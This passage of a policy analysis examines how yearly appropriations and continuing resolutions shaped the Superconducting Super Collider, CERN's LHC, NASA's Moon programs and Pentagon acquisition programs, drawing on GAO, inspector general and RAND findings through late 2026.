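The project's poor management is well documented. The contractor, an association of universities, was required to compare the cost of finished work with the plan, but gave the system for doing so low priority. The first full monthly report appeared in December 1992, almost four years after the contract began, and its numbers were wrong. GAO found that the company building the tunnels and surface buildings was 51% over budget and 19% behind schedule. The department replied that such early trends were unreliable. Some work had gone well. A major magnet test finished six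 weeks early, and the contracts for more than half of the ring tunnel came in within the estimate. Riordan thinks that new managers had the project under better control by 1993, but that Congress had already made up its mind.

The SSC's estimated cost rose by nearly $6 billion between 1987 and 1993. Late or reduced funding explains at most about $2.2 billion of this: the $0.6 billion increase in 1989 and at least $1.6 billion from Clinton's slower schedule. The new design and the costs that the department had left out explain the rest. By the end of FY1993 the project had received about 93% of the federal money that its first construction plan, from January 1989, called for by then. But even before the slower schedule, the estimated cost was 40% higher than in that plan.

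Yearly funding mattered more in deciding who could end the project. If Congress had appropriated the whole cost in 1989, opponents would have needed to pass a rescission in both chambers and overcome a possible veto. In October 1993 the president and a majority of the Senate still supported the SSC, but the project needed a new appropriation, so the House could stop it by refusing to agree. Full funding would not have protected it completely, because an appropriation of $5.9 billion would have run out before the ring was complete, and the managers would have had to ask Congress for billions more.

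### The case for canceling it

Many of the SSC's opponents were physicists. Philip Anderson, a Nobel laureate who studied solids and liquids, told Congress that his field had produced far more useful technology per dollar than particle physics, which received about ten times as much money per researcher. He and others also objected to exaggerated claims about practical benefits. A deputy energy secretary had suggested that work on the SSC's magnets made MRI scanners possible. Nicolaas Bloembergen, another Nobel laureate, answered that MRI would exist even if the country's main accelerator laboratory had never been built.

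The financial case for cancellation was also strong. In mid-1993 more than 80% of the work remained, including the mass production of magnets and other parts with a high technical risk. Nobody could say what the total cost would be, because the accounts were unreliable. Congress could not recover the $2 billion already spent, so members had to decide whether the SSC was worth another $9 billion or more. Slattery added that most states would pay more for it than they would get back. On this view, the yearly vote worked as it should, because it let Congress reconsider a promise it had made when the price was about half as high.

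The opponents later gained another argument. The SSC's most famous goal was to find the Higgs boson, a particle linked to the origin of mass, but European physicists announced its discovery in 2012 using a smaller machine, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), running at about half its design energy. Congress could not have known this in 1993. Even two years later, when Kevles wrote, physicists gave the LHC only a small chance of finding the particle.

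### How CERN paid for its collider

The LHC belongs to CERN, a laboratory near Geneva that European governments run together under a treaty signed in 1953. Each member state pays a share of the budget based on its national income. The money supports the whole laboratory, so a national parliament could not cut its funding for the LHC alone. CERN's income stays fairly level from year to year, while spending on an accelerator peaks midway through construction. CERN borrowed to cover part of the peak and repaid the loans from later contributions. The SSC's managers could not borrow, and had to persuade Congress to double their funding in four years.

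CERN's costs grew as well. Riordan reports that the LHC's price rose by over 50%, from 2.8 billion Swiss francs in 1996 to more than 4.3 billion in 2009. CERN's council, which represents the member governments and usually decides by consensus, dealt with a large overrun that appeared in 2001. It did not have to hold a public vote each year on whether to continue the project. The council had also been strict at the start, requiring CERN to obtain commitments from countries outside the treaty, including Japan, Russia and the United States, before it approved the LHC in 1996.

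So a very large accelerator can go well over budget and survive if its funding does not depend on a yearly vote. The comparison does not prove that this is why the LHC survived, because the two projects differed in almost every other way. CERN reused a 17-mile tunnel it had dug for an earlier machine, and experienced accelerator builders ran the project. The SSC's managers had to create a laboratory from nothing, which Riordan and his co-authors estimate added about $2 billion to the cost.

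A better test would be a smaller American collider, built at an existing laboratory and funded by yearly votes. Fermilab, near Chicago, proposed one in 1983 at a projected cost of about $600 million, but American physicists chose the SSC instead. Riordan believes Congress would probably have kept paying for the smaller machine. If he is right, the SSC was cancelled more because of its size than because its funding depended on a yearly vote.

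## NASA's Moon programs: redirected by successive presidents

The House ended the Super Collider against the president's wishes. With the Moon programs of NASA, the US space agency, presidents have more often been the ones who tried to cancel or redirect the work, while members of Congress kept funding it. NASA has had three Moon programs since 1961. Apollo landed astronauts on the Moon, Constellation never carried a crew, and Artemis flew four astronauts around the Moon in April 2026 but has not yet landed any.

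### Apollo's money peaked years before the landing

President John F. Kennedy asked Congress in May 1961, shortly before the new fiscal year began on July 1, to pay for landing a man on the Moon before the end of the decade. By NASA's count, Apollo received about $19.4 billion in all.

| Fiscal year | Apollo funding ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| 1962 | 0.2 |
| 1963 | 0.6 |
| 1964 | 2.3 |
| 1965 | 2.6 |
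| 1966 | 3.0 |
| 1967 | 2.9 |
| 1968 | 2.6 |
| 1969 | 2.0 |
| 1970 | 1.7 |
| 1971 | 0.9 |
| 1972 | 0.6 |
| 1973 | 0.1 |

Apollo's yearly funding had fallen more than 40% from its peak by FY1970, which began three weeks before the first Moon landing. Some of that fall was normal, since designing the rocket and building factories and launch pads cost more than the flights that followed. But the Vietnam War and new social programs were also competing for money. In 1968, while Lyndon Johnson was still president, NASA decided not to build any Saturn V Moon rockets beyond the 15 it had already ordered.

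Richard Nixon took office in January 1969. A year later NASA canceled Apollo 20, and in September 1970 it canceled two more landings, although it had already built most of the hardware for them. Some of the unused rocket stages are now in museums. The last crew left the Moon in December 1972.

Apollo is a weaker example of a project surviving a change of government than it might seem. Kennedy and Johnson were both Democrats, and their party controlled Congress throughout their terms. By the time Nixon, a Republican, took office, Congress had already approved about five-sixths of the money Apollo would receive. Nixon could cut the number of landings, but he had little to gain from stopping the first one, which was only six months away.

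### Constellation: a plan that needed more money than it got

In January 2004 President George W. Bush proposed to retire the space shuttle and return astronauts to the Moon by 2020. The resulting program, Constellation, had three main parts: the Orion crew capsule, the Ares I rocket to launch it, and the much larger Ares V rocket for heavy cargo. NASA expected to spend over $97 billion on the program through 2020, according to GAO's 2009 review, *NASA*. Up to $49 billion of this was for Ares I and Orion. The agency had already obligated more than $10 billion in contracts but did not yet know what the two would cost.

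The plan relied on savings from retiring the shuttle and later the International Space Station, and on the budget increases Bush had proposed. But NASA's budget grew more slowly than that. In 2009 a committee led by Norman Augustine, a former aerospace executive, concluded that NASA could not carry out the program with the money it was likely to get, and that sending astronauts beyond Earth orbit would take roughly $3 billion more a year.

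President Barack Obama proposed canceling Constellation in February 2010. He wanted private companies to carry astronauts to the space station while NASA developed technology for longer journeys. His budget set aside $2.5 billion over two years to close the program.

Part of that closing cost was a legal debt to the contractors. When the government ends a contract early for its own convenience, it normally has to cover costs such as settling with subcontractors and laying off staff. According to GAO's *NASA Needs to Better Assess Contract Termination Liability Risks*, NASA told Congress that these costs could come close to $1 billion. NASA and the companies disagreed about who was responsible for them. In June 2010 NASA calculated that the contractors were $991 million short of what they should have held back for a possible cancellation. It cited the Antideficiency Act and ordered the companies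 to find the money in their budgets for that year, which totaled about $3.5 billion. The threat of cancellation slowed the work before Congress had agreed to cancel anything.

Some members of Congress suspected NASA of deliberately withholding money from Constellation. GAO investigated for four months and found no evidence of this, SpaceNews reported. Some contractors had nevertheless begun moving people off the program because they expected it to end.

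### Paying for a program that everyone had agreed to end

Congress had already restricted NASA's ability to cancel Constellation. Senator Richard Shelby of Alabama, home of the NASA center that managed the Ares rockets, added a clause to the FY2010 appropriation. It barred NASA from using the money to end any part of Constellation or start a replacement until a later appropriation allowed it. In July 2010 Congress also barred NASA from terminating Constellation contracts for convenience that fiscal year.

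In October 2010 Obama signed an authorization act directing NASA to replace Constellation's vehicles with a new heavy rocket, the Space Launch System (SLS), and a crew capsule. But Congress did not pass an appropriation for the new program. NASA was running on a continuing resolution (CR), which carried forward the FY2010 clause along with the FY2010 money. The agency therefore had to keep paying for a program that the president and Congress had agreed to drop, and it could not begin the one they had chosen instead.

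In a letter to Congress, the NASA Office of Inspector General (2011) put Constellation spending at about $200 million a month. Newspapers had reported that nearly $500 million would be wasted by early March, but the inspector general arrived at a lower figure by asking managers which work they would have canceled or cut back if the law had allowed it. In October and November 2010 that work cost $71 million:

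- $27 million for ground operations, including a launch pad that NASA would have rebuilt later
- $26 million for Boeing's work on the Ares upper stage and its electronics
- $11 million for coordinating the contractors
- $7 million for mission control, software and training

The managers expected the total to reach $215 million by the end of February and over $575 million if the restriction lasted all year. The NASA Office of Inspector General later said the restriction lasted about six months. At the pace the managers forecast through February, six months would total roughly $260 million.

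The figure could be too high or too low. NASA would have spent some of the money anyway to keep staff and facilities ready. But the inspector general did not count spending on parts that NASA hoped to reuse, such as the J-2X engine, for which NASA had budgeted $213 million that year. The J-2X has never flown, because NASA later chose a different engine for the SLS upper stage.

NASA limited the damage by cutting its Constellation budget for FY2011 from a planned $5.3 billion to $2.4 billion and directing most of that to parts the new rocket might use. One senior official warned that before long "we would just be spending money to spend money". CRs usually harm a project by withholding money, but this one forced NASA to spend money on the wrong things. Senators discussed ways to fix the problem at a hearing on December 1, 2010, but the CR Congress passed later that month kept the restriction.

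### How the hardware outlived the program

The 2010 act required NASA to use Constellation's contracts, workforce and investments "to the extent practicable". Lockheed Martin kept its contract for Orion. The company that made the solid-fuel boosters for Ares I made similar ones for SLS, and Boeing, which had been designing the Ares upper stage, built the SLS core.

The destination changed more often than the vehicles. Obama planned to send astronauts to an asteroid and eventually to Mars. President Donald Trump redirected NASA to the Moon in 2017, and his administration named the program Artemis in 2019. President Joe Biden kept it. Congress had set a goal of flying SLS by the end of 2016, but the rocket first flew in November 2022, without a crew. Orion had been in development for almost 20 years, under four presidents, when it first carried astronauts in April 2026.

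Fortune (2026) put the cost of SLS at $24 billion. *NASA* (2026), GAO's yearly review of NASA's major projects, found that Orion had exceeded its $6.8 billion development baseline by about $3.5 billion.

### Artemis from 2025 to December 2026

In 2025, Trump proposed to phase out SLS and Orion, the rocket and capsule that his first administration had chosen for the return to the Moon. His FY2026 budget would have ended both after two more flights, replaced SLS with commercial rockets, and canceled Gateway, a small space station planned for lunar orbit. The White House argued that SLS cost $4 billion a launch and was 140% over budget, as quoted in Universe Today's *The White House Releases its 2026 Budget Request for NASA*. The budget would also have cut NASA's funding by 24% and canceled 19 of its 36 major projects.

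Spending bills in both chambers rejected the plan to wind down SLS, according to Ars Technica's *Lawmakers writing NASA's budget want a cheaper upper stage for the SLS* (2025). Congress kept NASA's FY2026 funding close to the previous year's level. Flying's *NASA Programs in Budget Crosshairs* credits Senator Ted Cruz of Texas with securing nearly $10 billion more through reconciliation, enough to fund SLS and Orion through the Artemis V mission. The House Science Committee's *A Review of the President's Budget Request* lists $7.42 billion of reconciliation money for the part of NASA that runs Artemis, of which $1.775 billion becomes available in FY2027.

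This money made SLS harder to cancel. In its next budget, for FY2027, the administration requested 15.5% more for SLS, Orion and their ground systems. The money protected Gateway less. In March 2026 NASA announced that it would pause the station and build a base on the Moon's surface instead, although it still requested $750 million of reconciliation money under Gateway's name in its budget.

NASA had announced the first part of this new plan in February 2026. NASA would fly one standard version of SLS more often and stop developing a more powerful one. It also added a test mission in Earth orbit, now called Artemis III, and moved the first landing to Artemis IV in early 2028. The changes left four systems without their intended use, and the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Management of Programs and Projects after Mission Termination* (2026) examined what happened to each. The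 amounts below are contract values, which can be higher than the amounts spent.

| System | Early contract value | Value when stopped | First delivery date | Projected delivery had work continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLS upper stage (Boeing) | $962 million | almost $2 billion | March 2021 | November 2028 |
| Adapter joining the upper stage to Orion (Dynetics) | $131 million | $353 million | August 2021 | May 2030 |
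| Second mobile launch tower (Bechtel) | $383 million | almost $1.6 billion | March 2023 | December 2026 |
| Gateway living module (Northrop Grumman) | $1.3 billion | $1.9 billion | May 2025 | July 2031 |

The combined value had grown from $2.8 billion to $5.9 billion, partly because plans changed. For the adapter, changes that NASA ordered added $203 million, while the contractor's own overruns added $62 million. For the launch tower, the contractor, Bechtel, caused more of the increase than NASA's changes did, because it had underestimated the work. NASA made that problem worse by ordering the tower before it had settled the design of the upper stage. The upper stage was the main reason for building a second tower, so the tower lost its purpose when NASA dropped the stage.

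The administration also reduced NASA's workforce without an appropriation. In 2025 about 4,000 civil servants, nearly 22% of the workforce, left after accepting incentives to resign or retire. GAO found that the departures had affected 25 of the 36 major projects. In February 2026 NASA said it would start hiring again.

For FY2027 the White House requested $18.8 billion for NASA, compared with $24.4 billion the year before. The continuing resolution (CR) that took effect on October 1 kept NASA at the old level, according to Marcia Smith's *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President* (2026). This protected most of the agency from cuts, but it held Artemis to the previous year's $7.8 billion when the White House wanted $8.5 billion.

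On November 23, 2026, the White House asked Congress to include $2 billion for Artemis in the next continuing resolution (CR), among other exceptions. It said the money would speed up work on spacesuits, thrusters, habitats and SLS hardware, and that the work would miss its deadline without it (Smith, 2026, *White House Requests Billions for NASA, Golden Dome in Next CR*). If the $2 billion came on top of the existing rate, Artemis would receive more than the White House had requested for the whole year. The administration wants a landing in 2028, before China gets there and before Trump leaves office. On December 6, five days before the current CR was due to expire, Congress had still not decided what the next one would contain (Smith, 2026, *What's Happening in Space Policy December 6-12, 2026*).

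### How often a change of power ends a program

Three Moon programs are too few to show what a change of administration usually does. Political scientists have looked for a pattern in much larger samples.

*After Enactment* (Berry, Burden and Howell, 2010) tracked federal domestic programs created between 1971 and 2003, recording each program's yearly spending and whether Congress restructured or ended it. Terminations and restructurings were common, contrary to the popular belief that federal programs last forever. The more a later Congress differed in party makeup from the one that created a program, the more likely it was to end, change or cut that program. A program depends on the coalition that passed it, so it can lose support in an election even if the program has not changed.

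The presidency matters too. Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, used the government's official manual to list 426 agencies created between 1946 and 1997. He estimated each agency's hazard rate, the chance that an agency still in existence would be terminated in a given year. By the end of 1997, 251 of the agencies (59%) were gone. Lewis's article gives the share as 62%, but The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths* gives the correct figure.

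An agency's yearly risk of termination was about 67% higher when the president came from a different party than the one in office at its creation. The risk was about twice as high when one party held both the presidency and Congress as when control was divided. It was highest for an agency created under one party's full control and then exposed to the other's, for which Lewis reports a 236% increase. He seems to have added the separate effects, but in his kind of model they multiply, which would make the risk nearly five times as high. Agencies created by law were about half as likely to be terminated as those created by executive order. A separate budget line made no clear difference.

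Constellation fits the most dangerous case in Lewis's study. It began under a Republican president and Congress, and a Democratic president canceled it while Democrats controlled both chambers. Yet Artemis survived the same kind of change in 2021. The comparison is limited because Lewis studied whole agencies, not research institutions or individual programs. He also counted an agency as terminated if it lost its name, place and function, even when some of its staff and work continued elsewhere. By a similar standard, Constellation was terminated in 2010, although Lockheed Martin's engineers kept building the same capsule.

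### What spread contracts protect, and what they cost

Those engineers, and others like them in many states, help explain why the hardware survived. Suppose a cheaper rocket would save taxpayers $2 billion a year. That is about $4.6 million for each of the 435 House districts, which few voters would notice. A district with 2,000 jobs on the existing rocket, each worth $150,000 in pay and benefits, would lose $300 million a year. Its representative has a much stronger reason to defend the existing rocket than most other members have to oppose it. Those members may also want that representative's vote for a project of their own.

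Spreading contracts across many states is not enough to protect a program. NASA has often pointed out that companies in all 50 states work on Artemis, but the Super Collider had contracts in 43 states and the House still voted by almost two to one to end it. Most of the collider's lasting jobs would have been in Texas, while NASA has had large centers in Texas, Florida, Alabama, Mississippi and Louisiana since the 1960s. Those states' representatives have had decades to gain seats on the committees that fund and oversee NASA. Shelby could protect Constellation with one clause in an appropriations bill, and Cruz chaired the Senate committee responsible for NASA when he secured the reconciliation money. Brian Babin, who leads House oversight of the agency, represents the district that contains Johnson Space Center.

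This protection reduces NASA's freedom to choose a design. In early 2011, NASA officials told the inspector general that they were staying close to the Ares rocket because a completely new rocket would take more time and money, and because the law called for reusing what they had. The first reason alone might have led to the same choice, but the legal requirement made it harder to pick a cheaper design from another company or to change plans later.

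Support from Congress can also weaken NASA's position with its contractors. A company that expects Congress to keep its project alive has less to fear from a bad review. NASA rated Boeing's work on the upper stage "unsatisfactory" for the period ending in May 2025, more than four years after the original delivery date, and Boeing kept working on it until NASA changed the whole mission plan. The inspector general does not blame politics for this, and the contracts were part of the problem, because most repaid the companies' costs and added a fee, so NASA paid for the overruns.

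Defenders of SLS can point out that it has flown astronauts around the Moon, while the commercial alternatives have not. The main demonstrations of the commercial lunar lander that Artemis depends on have also been delayed by more than a year. If Congress had let Obama cancel the whole Moon program in 2010, NASA might have had a cheaper rocket by now, or the next president might have cancelled the replacement program too.

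The protection has also been uneven. Congress ordered the more powerful upper stage in 2015, but NASA stopped work on it in 2026. Boeing continues to build the core of the standard SLS, which probably made the loss of the upper stage easier for its supporters to accept. About a week before Artemis II flew, NASA asked Boeing's competitors what they could offer for later Moon missions.

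## Pentagon programs under continuing resolutions

The continuing resolution (CR) of late 2010 harmed NASA by making it spend money on a program it was closing. Department of Defense officials, by contrast, usually complain that CRs keep them from spending enough on programs that are starting or growing. The Pentagon received about $320 billion for research and equipment purchases in FY2024, and several groups of auditors and researchers have tried to measure how CRs affect those programs.

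The Pentagon has operated under a CR in all but 12 of the last 49 fiscal years, according to GAO's *Defense Budget* (2026). GAO's first version gave the figure as all but 4, and GAO corrected it two weeks later. From FY2011 to FY2025, the Pentagon averaged about 123 days a year under CRs. The Congressional Research Service counted an average of 32 days a year from FY2002 to FY2009.

### What a CR lets a program spend

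Last year's rate is a problem for a program that is supposed to grow. Suppose one had $400 million last year and plans to commit $1 billion this year, but Congress takes 123 days, until January 31, to pass the full appropriation. Until then the program may commit

$400 million × 123/365 = $135 million.

If it spreads its work evenly over the year, its plan needs

$1,000 million × 123/365 = $337 million.

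The program therefore has 40% of what it needs, even if nobody in Congress objects to the larger budget. The table compares it with a program whose budget stays the same and with a new program.

| Program ($ million) | Last year | Plan for this year | Needed in 123 days | Allowed in 123 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 400 | 400 | 135 | 135 |
| Growing | 400 | 1,000 | 337 | 135 |
| New | 0 | 400 | 135 | 0 |

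A continuing resolution (CR) hardly affects a program with steady funding. A new program cannot commit any funds under a CR, and because a CR forbids new starts, the department cannot help by moving CR money to it from another program.

The $135 million is a maximum. GAO's *Defense Budget* (2021) explains that the White House budget office (OMB) releases an account's money in proportion to either the share of the year that the CR covers or the share of its money that the account has usually committed by the date the CR ends, whichever is lower. If the account usually commits 20% of its money by the end of January, the growing program would get only $80 million.

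When the full appropriation passes, the growing program has $865 million left to commit in 242 days, or $3.6 million a day, more than three times its rate under the CR. It can't reach that pace on February 1. Officials who manage the F-35 fighter told GAO that new money can take four to six weeks to reach them, and that approving it for new work can take another 30 days. The program does not lose money it hasn't committed by September 30, because the Pentagon's research money usually lasts two years and its procurement money three.

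CRs also bar the Pentagon from raising production rates. The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the Impact of Continuing Resolutions on DoD Acquisition Programs* (2025) reports that the Space Force planned to buy 10 rocket launches for military satellites in FY2024 but could buy only three, the previous year's number, until Congress passed the full appropriation in March 2024. The audit also describes Space Data Fusion, a program that connects the sensors that track objects in orbit and closely matches the growing program in the table. Its budget was expected to rise from $58 million to $205 million that year, but the CR held it at the old rate for almost six months.

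Few programs get an anomaly, which is an exception to the limits of a continuing resolution (CR). For FY2024 the military services asked for 87 anomalies for research and procurement programs, including 48 for new starts. The Pentagon's budget office forwarded 46 of them to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), and Congress put one in the first CR of the year, allowing $621 million for a second Columbia-class submarine. From FY2010 to FY2020 the Pentagon asked OMB for 1,258 anomalies of all kinds, and Congress enacted 40.

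### Penalties after the money arrives

A program can lose money because of a CR even after the CR ends. The Pentagon and the military services compare each program's commitments with spending benchmarks, and may take money from programs that are behind. In its guidance for the FY2024 midyear review, the Pentagon said that programs could not use CRs to excuse poor performance. The Air Force compared Space Data Fusion's commitments with a larger budget that the program had never had the chance to use, and cut the program by $15 million.

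The Navy's program for new T-AGOS ships, which listen for submarines, had similar trouble for years. It was a new start in FY2018, so it could get no money until Congress passed the full appropriation on March 23, 2018, and the funds did not arrive until May 11. Because the program had committed so little, the Navy cut its $12 million for the year to $7 million. The program lost another $1.8 million in FY2021 and missed its benchmarks every year until FY2023. By March 2023 it was almost two years behind schedule. Program officials blame the late start for all of this, but a seven-month delay in the first year can't explain a delay of almost two years without the cuts that followed.

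The Pentagon could stop these penalties without help from Congress. Budget officials told the DoD Inspector General that they do consider the length of a continuing resolution and have to assess programs to decide where to move money.

### What GAO measured in 2026

Senators asked GAO to find out how continuing resolutions affect particular Pentagon activities and programs. For the case studies in its 2026 report, GAO picked activities and programs that continuing resolutions were likely to affect, so the cases show what can go wrong but not how often. Much of the evidence is officials' own accounts, which GAO checked against documents where it could.

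GAO also surveyed 90 of the Pentagon's thousands of acquisition programs between March and May 2024, and 74 replied. GAO asked open-ended questions about the effects of continuing resolutions since FY2022, and two analysts sorted the answers. Thirty-six programs (49%) reported schedule effects, such as late contracts or deliveries. Twenty-two reported financial effects, including 17 that also reported schedule effects. Thirty-three programs (45%) reported little or no effect.

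These percentages do not apply to the Pentagon as a whole, because GAO looked for programs with large budgets or large changes in funding. A CR hurts programs most when their budgets are about to jump. The survey also began just as a CR period of almost six months was ending, when the problems would have been fresh in officials' minds.

The spending records are better evidence because they don't depend on anyone's memory. GAO compared years when CRs lasted three months or less with years when they lasted longer. The table shows how much of each appropriation the Pentagon committed in each quarter of its first year, as a percentage of the total it eventually committed.

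| Type of money | CR length | Oct–Dec | Jan–Mar | Apr–Jun | Jul–Sep | First-year total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Short | 12 | 29 | 23 | 20 | 84 |
| Research | Long | 13 | 18 | 23 | 27 | 81 |
| Procurement | Short | 9 | 25 | 20 | 20 | 74 |
| Procurement | Long | 10 | 14 | 18 | 25 | 67 |

First-quarter commitments are about the same in short-CR and long-CR years, because both begin under a CR. They diverge between January and March, when programs in the short-CR years have their full appropriations. By the end of March, commitments in the long-CR years are 10 percentage points behind for both research and procurement. Research programs make up most of the difference by September 30, but procurement remains about seven points behind and has to catch up in later years. Operating money, which pays for training and maintenance, shows no clear pattern.

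GAO then used a regression, a statistical method for estimating how one quantity varies with others, to check that the differences were not due to chance or to the mix of military departments. In simplified form, the model for the first seven months of the year was:

share committed by April 30 = a + b × (short CR) + c × (no CR) + adjustments for each military department

"Short CR" is 1 in years with three months or less of continuing resolutions (CRs) and 0 in other years. "No CR" is 1 only in FY2019, the one year in the data when the Pentagon had its full appropriation on time. The coefficient *b* is the average difference between short-CR and long-CR years, and *c* is any further difference in FY2019. A second version of the model used the share committed in August and September.

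| Difference, in percentage points | Procurement | Research |
|---|---|---|
| By April 30: short-CR years compared with long | +14.6 | +12.2 |
| By April 30: further difference in FY2019 | +4.7 | +2.5 |
| August–September: short-CR years compared with long | −4.8 | −3.0 |
| August–September: further difference in FY2019 | −2.8 | −1.8 |

By the end of April, the average Air Force procurement item had committed 44.5% of its money in years with short continuing resolutions and 29.9% in years with long ones. For a $1 billion purchase, that 14.6-point gap means $146 million less under contract. For research, GAO's separate estimates of the gap were about 5 points for the Air Force, 12 for the Navy and 18 for the Army.

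GAO concluded that chance was unlikely to explain the link between long CRs and late commitments, but it could not establish that the CRs caused the delay. The model uses almost 7,000 records for each type of money, but they come from only nine or ten fiscal years, and each year has a single CR length. If the Pentagon's priorities or leaders also changed in the long-CR years, the model can't separate the effects. It also provides little evidence of how the Pentagon would perform if Congress always finished on time, because FY2019 is a single example and managers had probably planned for a CR that year too. A late commitment doesn't always delay a weapon, since the program may have slack in its schedule.

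### When a delay raises the price

For some programs, the harm from a continuing resolution (CR) can be measured in dollars. The Space Force planned to buy two GPS satellites in FY2021, but the CR limited it to one, the previous year's quantity. The contract price per satellite depended on the number ordered, so the government paid $10.4 million more for each.

The Navy's contracts for Arleigh Burke-class destroyers now allow for funding delays under continuing resolutions (CRs). Earlier contracts required the government to have its money ready by March each year, and the contract for FY2023 to FY2027 moved that date to the end of June. The DoD Inspector General reports that the program projected up to nine months of extra inflation, which would add about $80 million in FY2026. This is the largest CR-related cost the auditors give for a weapons program, and it equals about 0.025% of the Pentagon's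 yearly budget for research and procurement.

The Marine Corps buys its Amphibious Combat Vehicles, which carry troops from ship to shore, in several small orders so that production can continue during a continuing resolution. Officials believe one large order would be cheaper, but they can't say by how much because they never negotiated a price for one. They estimate that placing orders later in the year than planned cost $17.7 million from FY2022 to FY2024 because exchange rates changed. Exchange rates can also move in the buyer's favor, so this loss was partly bad luck.

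GAO reports that officials at Joint Base San Antonio in Texas listed 13 building and repair projects that CRs had delayed in FY2024. The government had estimated their total cost at $20.4 million, but the contracts came to $33.8 million, or 66% more. Repairs to one dormitory's cooling system account for more than two-thirds of the increase, and two projects cost less than estimated. Construction prices don't normally rise by two-thirds in a few months, so some of the estimates were probably too low to begin with. A heating and cooling job at the same base is a better example of a price rising during a delay. A contractor first quoted about $400,000, then quoted $78,000 more when the base asked for bids again later in the year.

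Continuing resolutions (CRs) also use up staff time. The managers of a missile-warning satellite program made 50 corrections to their accounts in FY2024 and thought they would have needed about 13 without CRs. F-35 officials estimated that their financial staff spend a fifth of their time adjusting the budget to CRs. Several short CRs create more of this work than one long one, because the Pentagon has to distribute the money again each time, which takes about a month.

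### Studies that found little harm

GAO had reached a much milder conclusion in its 2021 report. It reviewed all 254 status reports on major weapons programs that the military services sent to Congress for FY2017 to FY2019. The reports specifically cited continuing resolutions as a possible cause of delays or higher costs for only seven programs. Officials from all seven told GAO that these problems had not occurred.

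The Army worried that a CR would delay production of a new armored vehicle, but the decision to start production was not due until after the full appropriation passed. The Marine Corps wanted 56 Amphibious Combat Vehicles in FY2020, up from 30 the year before. It ordered 30 under the CR and 26 afterward, with no effect on cost or schedule. Officials told GAO that this might not always work, and a few years later the same program reported the $17.7 million loss.

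In *Operating Under a Continuing Resolution*, RAND, a research institute that does much of its work for the Pentagon, examined 151 procurement awards from FY2013 to FY2015, a period that included some very long CRs. Its researchers checked whether the contracts came later or the unit costs were higher than the president's budgets had projected. They also compared these awards with ones planned for FY1999, when CRs lasted only three weeks. RAND found no strong evidence that CRs caused delays or raised costs, even for purchases that Pentagon staff had specifically worried about. It called the work a limited first step and warned readers not to conclude that the concerns were misplaced.

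Continuing resolutions may hurt purchases of services more than purchases of goods. *Measuring the Effects of Federal Budget Dysfunction* examined Marine Corps purchase orders from 2016 to 2019 and found several effects of continuing resolutions, mostly on orders for services. GAO's 2021 review of weapons programs and RAND's study of procurement awards would have missed most of these effects.

### Why officials report more harm than researchers find

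The main reason is probably that managers now expect a CR every year and plan around it. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Pentagon's school for program managers tells them to treat late appropriations as the norm. The managers of the KC-46 tanker avoid signing contracts in October, and one of the Army's ammunition offices waits until early March to start its production awards. If a program moves a contract from October to March in its plan and then signs it in March, RAND's method would miss the five-month delay because it compares the plan with the result. It would also miss the destroyers' extra inflation if the Navy had already included it in the projected price.

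Officials also write their warnings before they know how long a continuing resolution will last, and often to win an anomaly, which is an exception to its limits. Before FY2018, the Pentagon listed about 75 weapons programs that a ban on new starts would delay and almost 40 that the limit on production would affect. Such a list describes what could happen if Congress does nothing. Managers then work around the limits by splitting an order, using money left from earlier years or borrowing from another program in the same account. The Army avoided a shortfall in its Stinger missile purchases by combining its order with those of other buyers, which took a lot of planning but caused no recorded delay.

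Nobody has kept good enough records to establish how continuing resolutions (CRs) affect Pentagon programs. The DoD Inspector General found that the Pentagon reports the expected effects to Congress each year but does not track the actual ones. Many officials said that CRs had hurt their programs but could not supply details. The inspector general recommended that the Pentagon track the actual effects, but the comptroller had not responded when the audit came out.

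The studies conflict less than they seem to. Most established programs can get through a CR of two or three months with extra paperwork and some lost discounts, so an average across many programs will show little damage. The rules do much more harm to new or fast-growing programs, and to almost any program when the CR lasts half the year. A government AI project would probably be more vulnerable during its first few years, when its budget would have to grow fastest.

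### A proposal to let approved projects start

In March 2024 a commission that Congress had created to study the Pentagon's budget process proposed allowing a new project to begin during a continuing resolution if the president's budget included it and the relevant House and Senate committees had approved it. Programs that met the same test would also be allowed to increase production or speed up development. In 2019 a panel on defense purchasing had gone further, recommending that Congress permit all new projects to start during a continuing resolution if it had provided enough money.

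The Pentagon partially endorsed the commission's proposal in August 2024. It did not endorse another recommendation, on the spending benchmarks that had cost Space Data Fusion $15 million. The Pentagon's support isn't enough to put the proposal into effect, because only Congress can change what a continuing resolution allows.

The commission's proposal would protect a project that had support in both chambers and was only waiting for Congress to finish unrelated bills. But it wouldn't provide extra money, so if a CR still held the whole account at last year's level, the department would have to take the new project's funding from older ones, at least until the full appropriation passed. The commission's test also relies on committees, and the full chambers don't always agree with them. In 1992, the House voted to end the Super Collider although its Appropriations Committee had recommended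 funding it. Under the commission's rule, the department could spend several months signing contracts for a project in that position before the House rejected it.

The full-year continuing resolution (CR) for FY2025 gave the Pentagon more flexibility than an ordinary CR. According to GAO, it let the Pentagon begin new projects if the House or Senate appropriations committee had provided for them in its defense bill, unless Congress had prohibited them the year before. It also raised the limit on transfers between accounts from $6 billion to $8 billion. Because it was late in the year, Congress let the department commit up to 40% of its one-year money in the last two months, twice the usual limit. These provisions came almost six months into the fiscal year, after two ordinary CRs with the usual ban on new starts.

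### The CR for FY2027

Congress passed its continuing resolution for FY2027 early. In July 2026 the House passed a version that would have lasted until December 4, as CBS News reported in *House passes short-term bill to punt government funding fight past midterm elections* (2026). On September 1 it cleared the final version, which runs to December 11 and avoided a shutdown before the November elections.

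On November 23 the White House sent Congress a 12-page list of the anomalies it wants in the next continuing resolution. Rosenberg (2026), in *White House Sends Congress 'Anomalies' Requests for Stopgap Funding*, counts requests for 22 Pentagon programs, with more to come. The requests include over $21 billion for two submarine programs and $5 billion for the Golden Dome missile defense program. The White House also wants permission to start buying a new class of battleship, and says a delay would affect its cost and delivery date. It warns of a cancellation charge for the Tomahawk missile if funding does not arrive by June 2027.

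Congress had not agreed on a new CR by December 7, four days before the deadline. Some members wanted to combine government funding with the annual defense policy bill and the farm bill, according to Political Wire's *Congress Faces Crunch Time for Government Funding* (2026), quoting Semafor. The Freedom Caucus, a group of conservative House Republicans, opposed combining them and had enough votes to block the procedural step that normally brings a bill to the floor. House leaders could avoid that step by suspending the rules, but the bill would then need a two-thirds majority.

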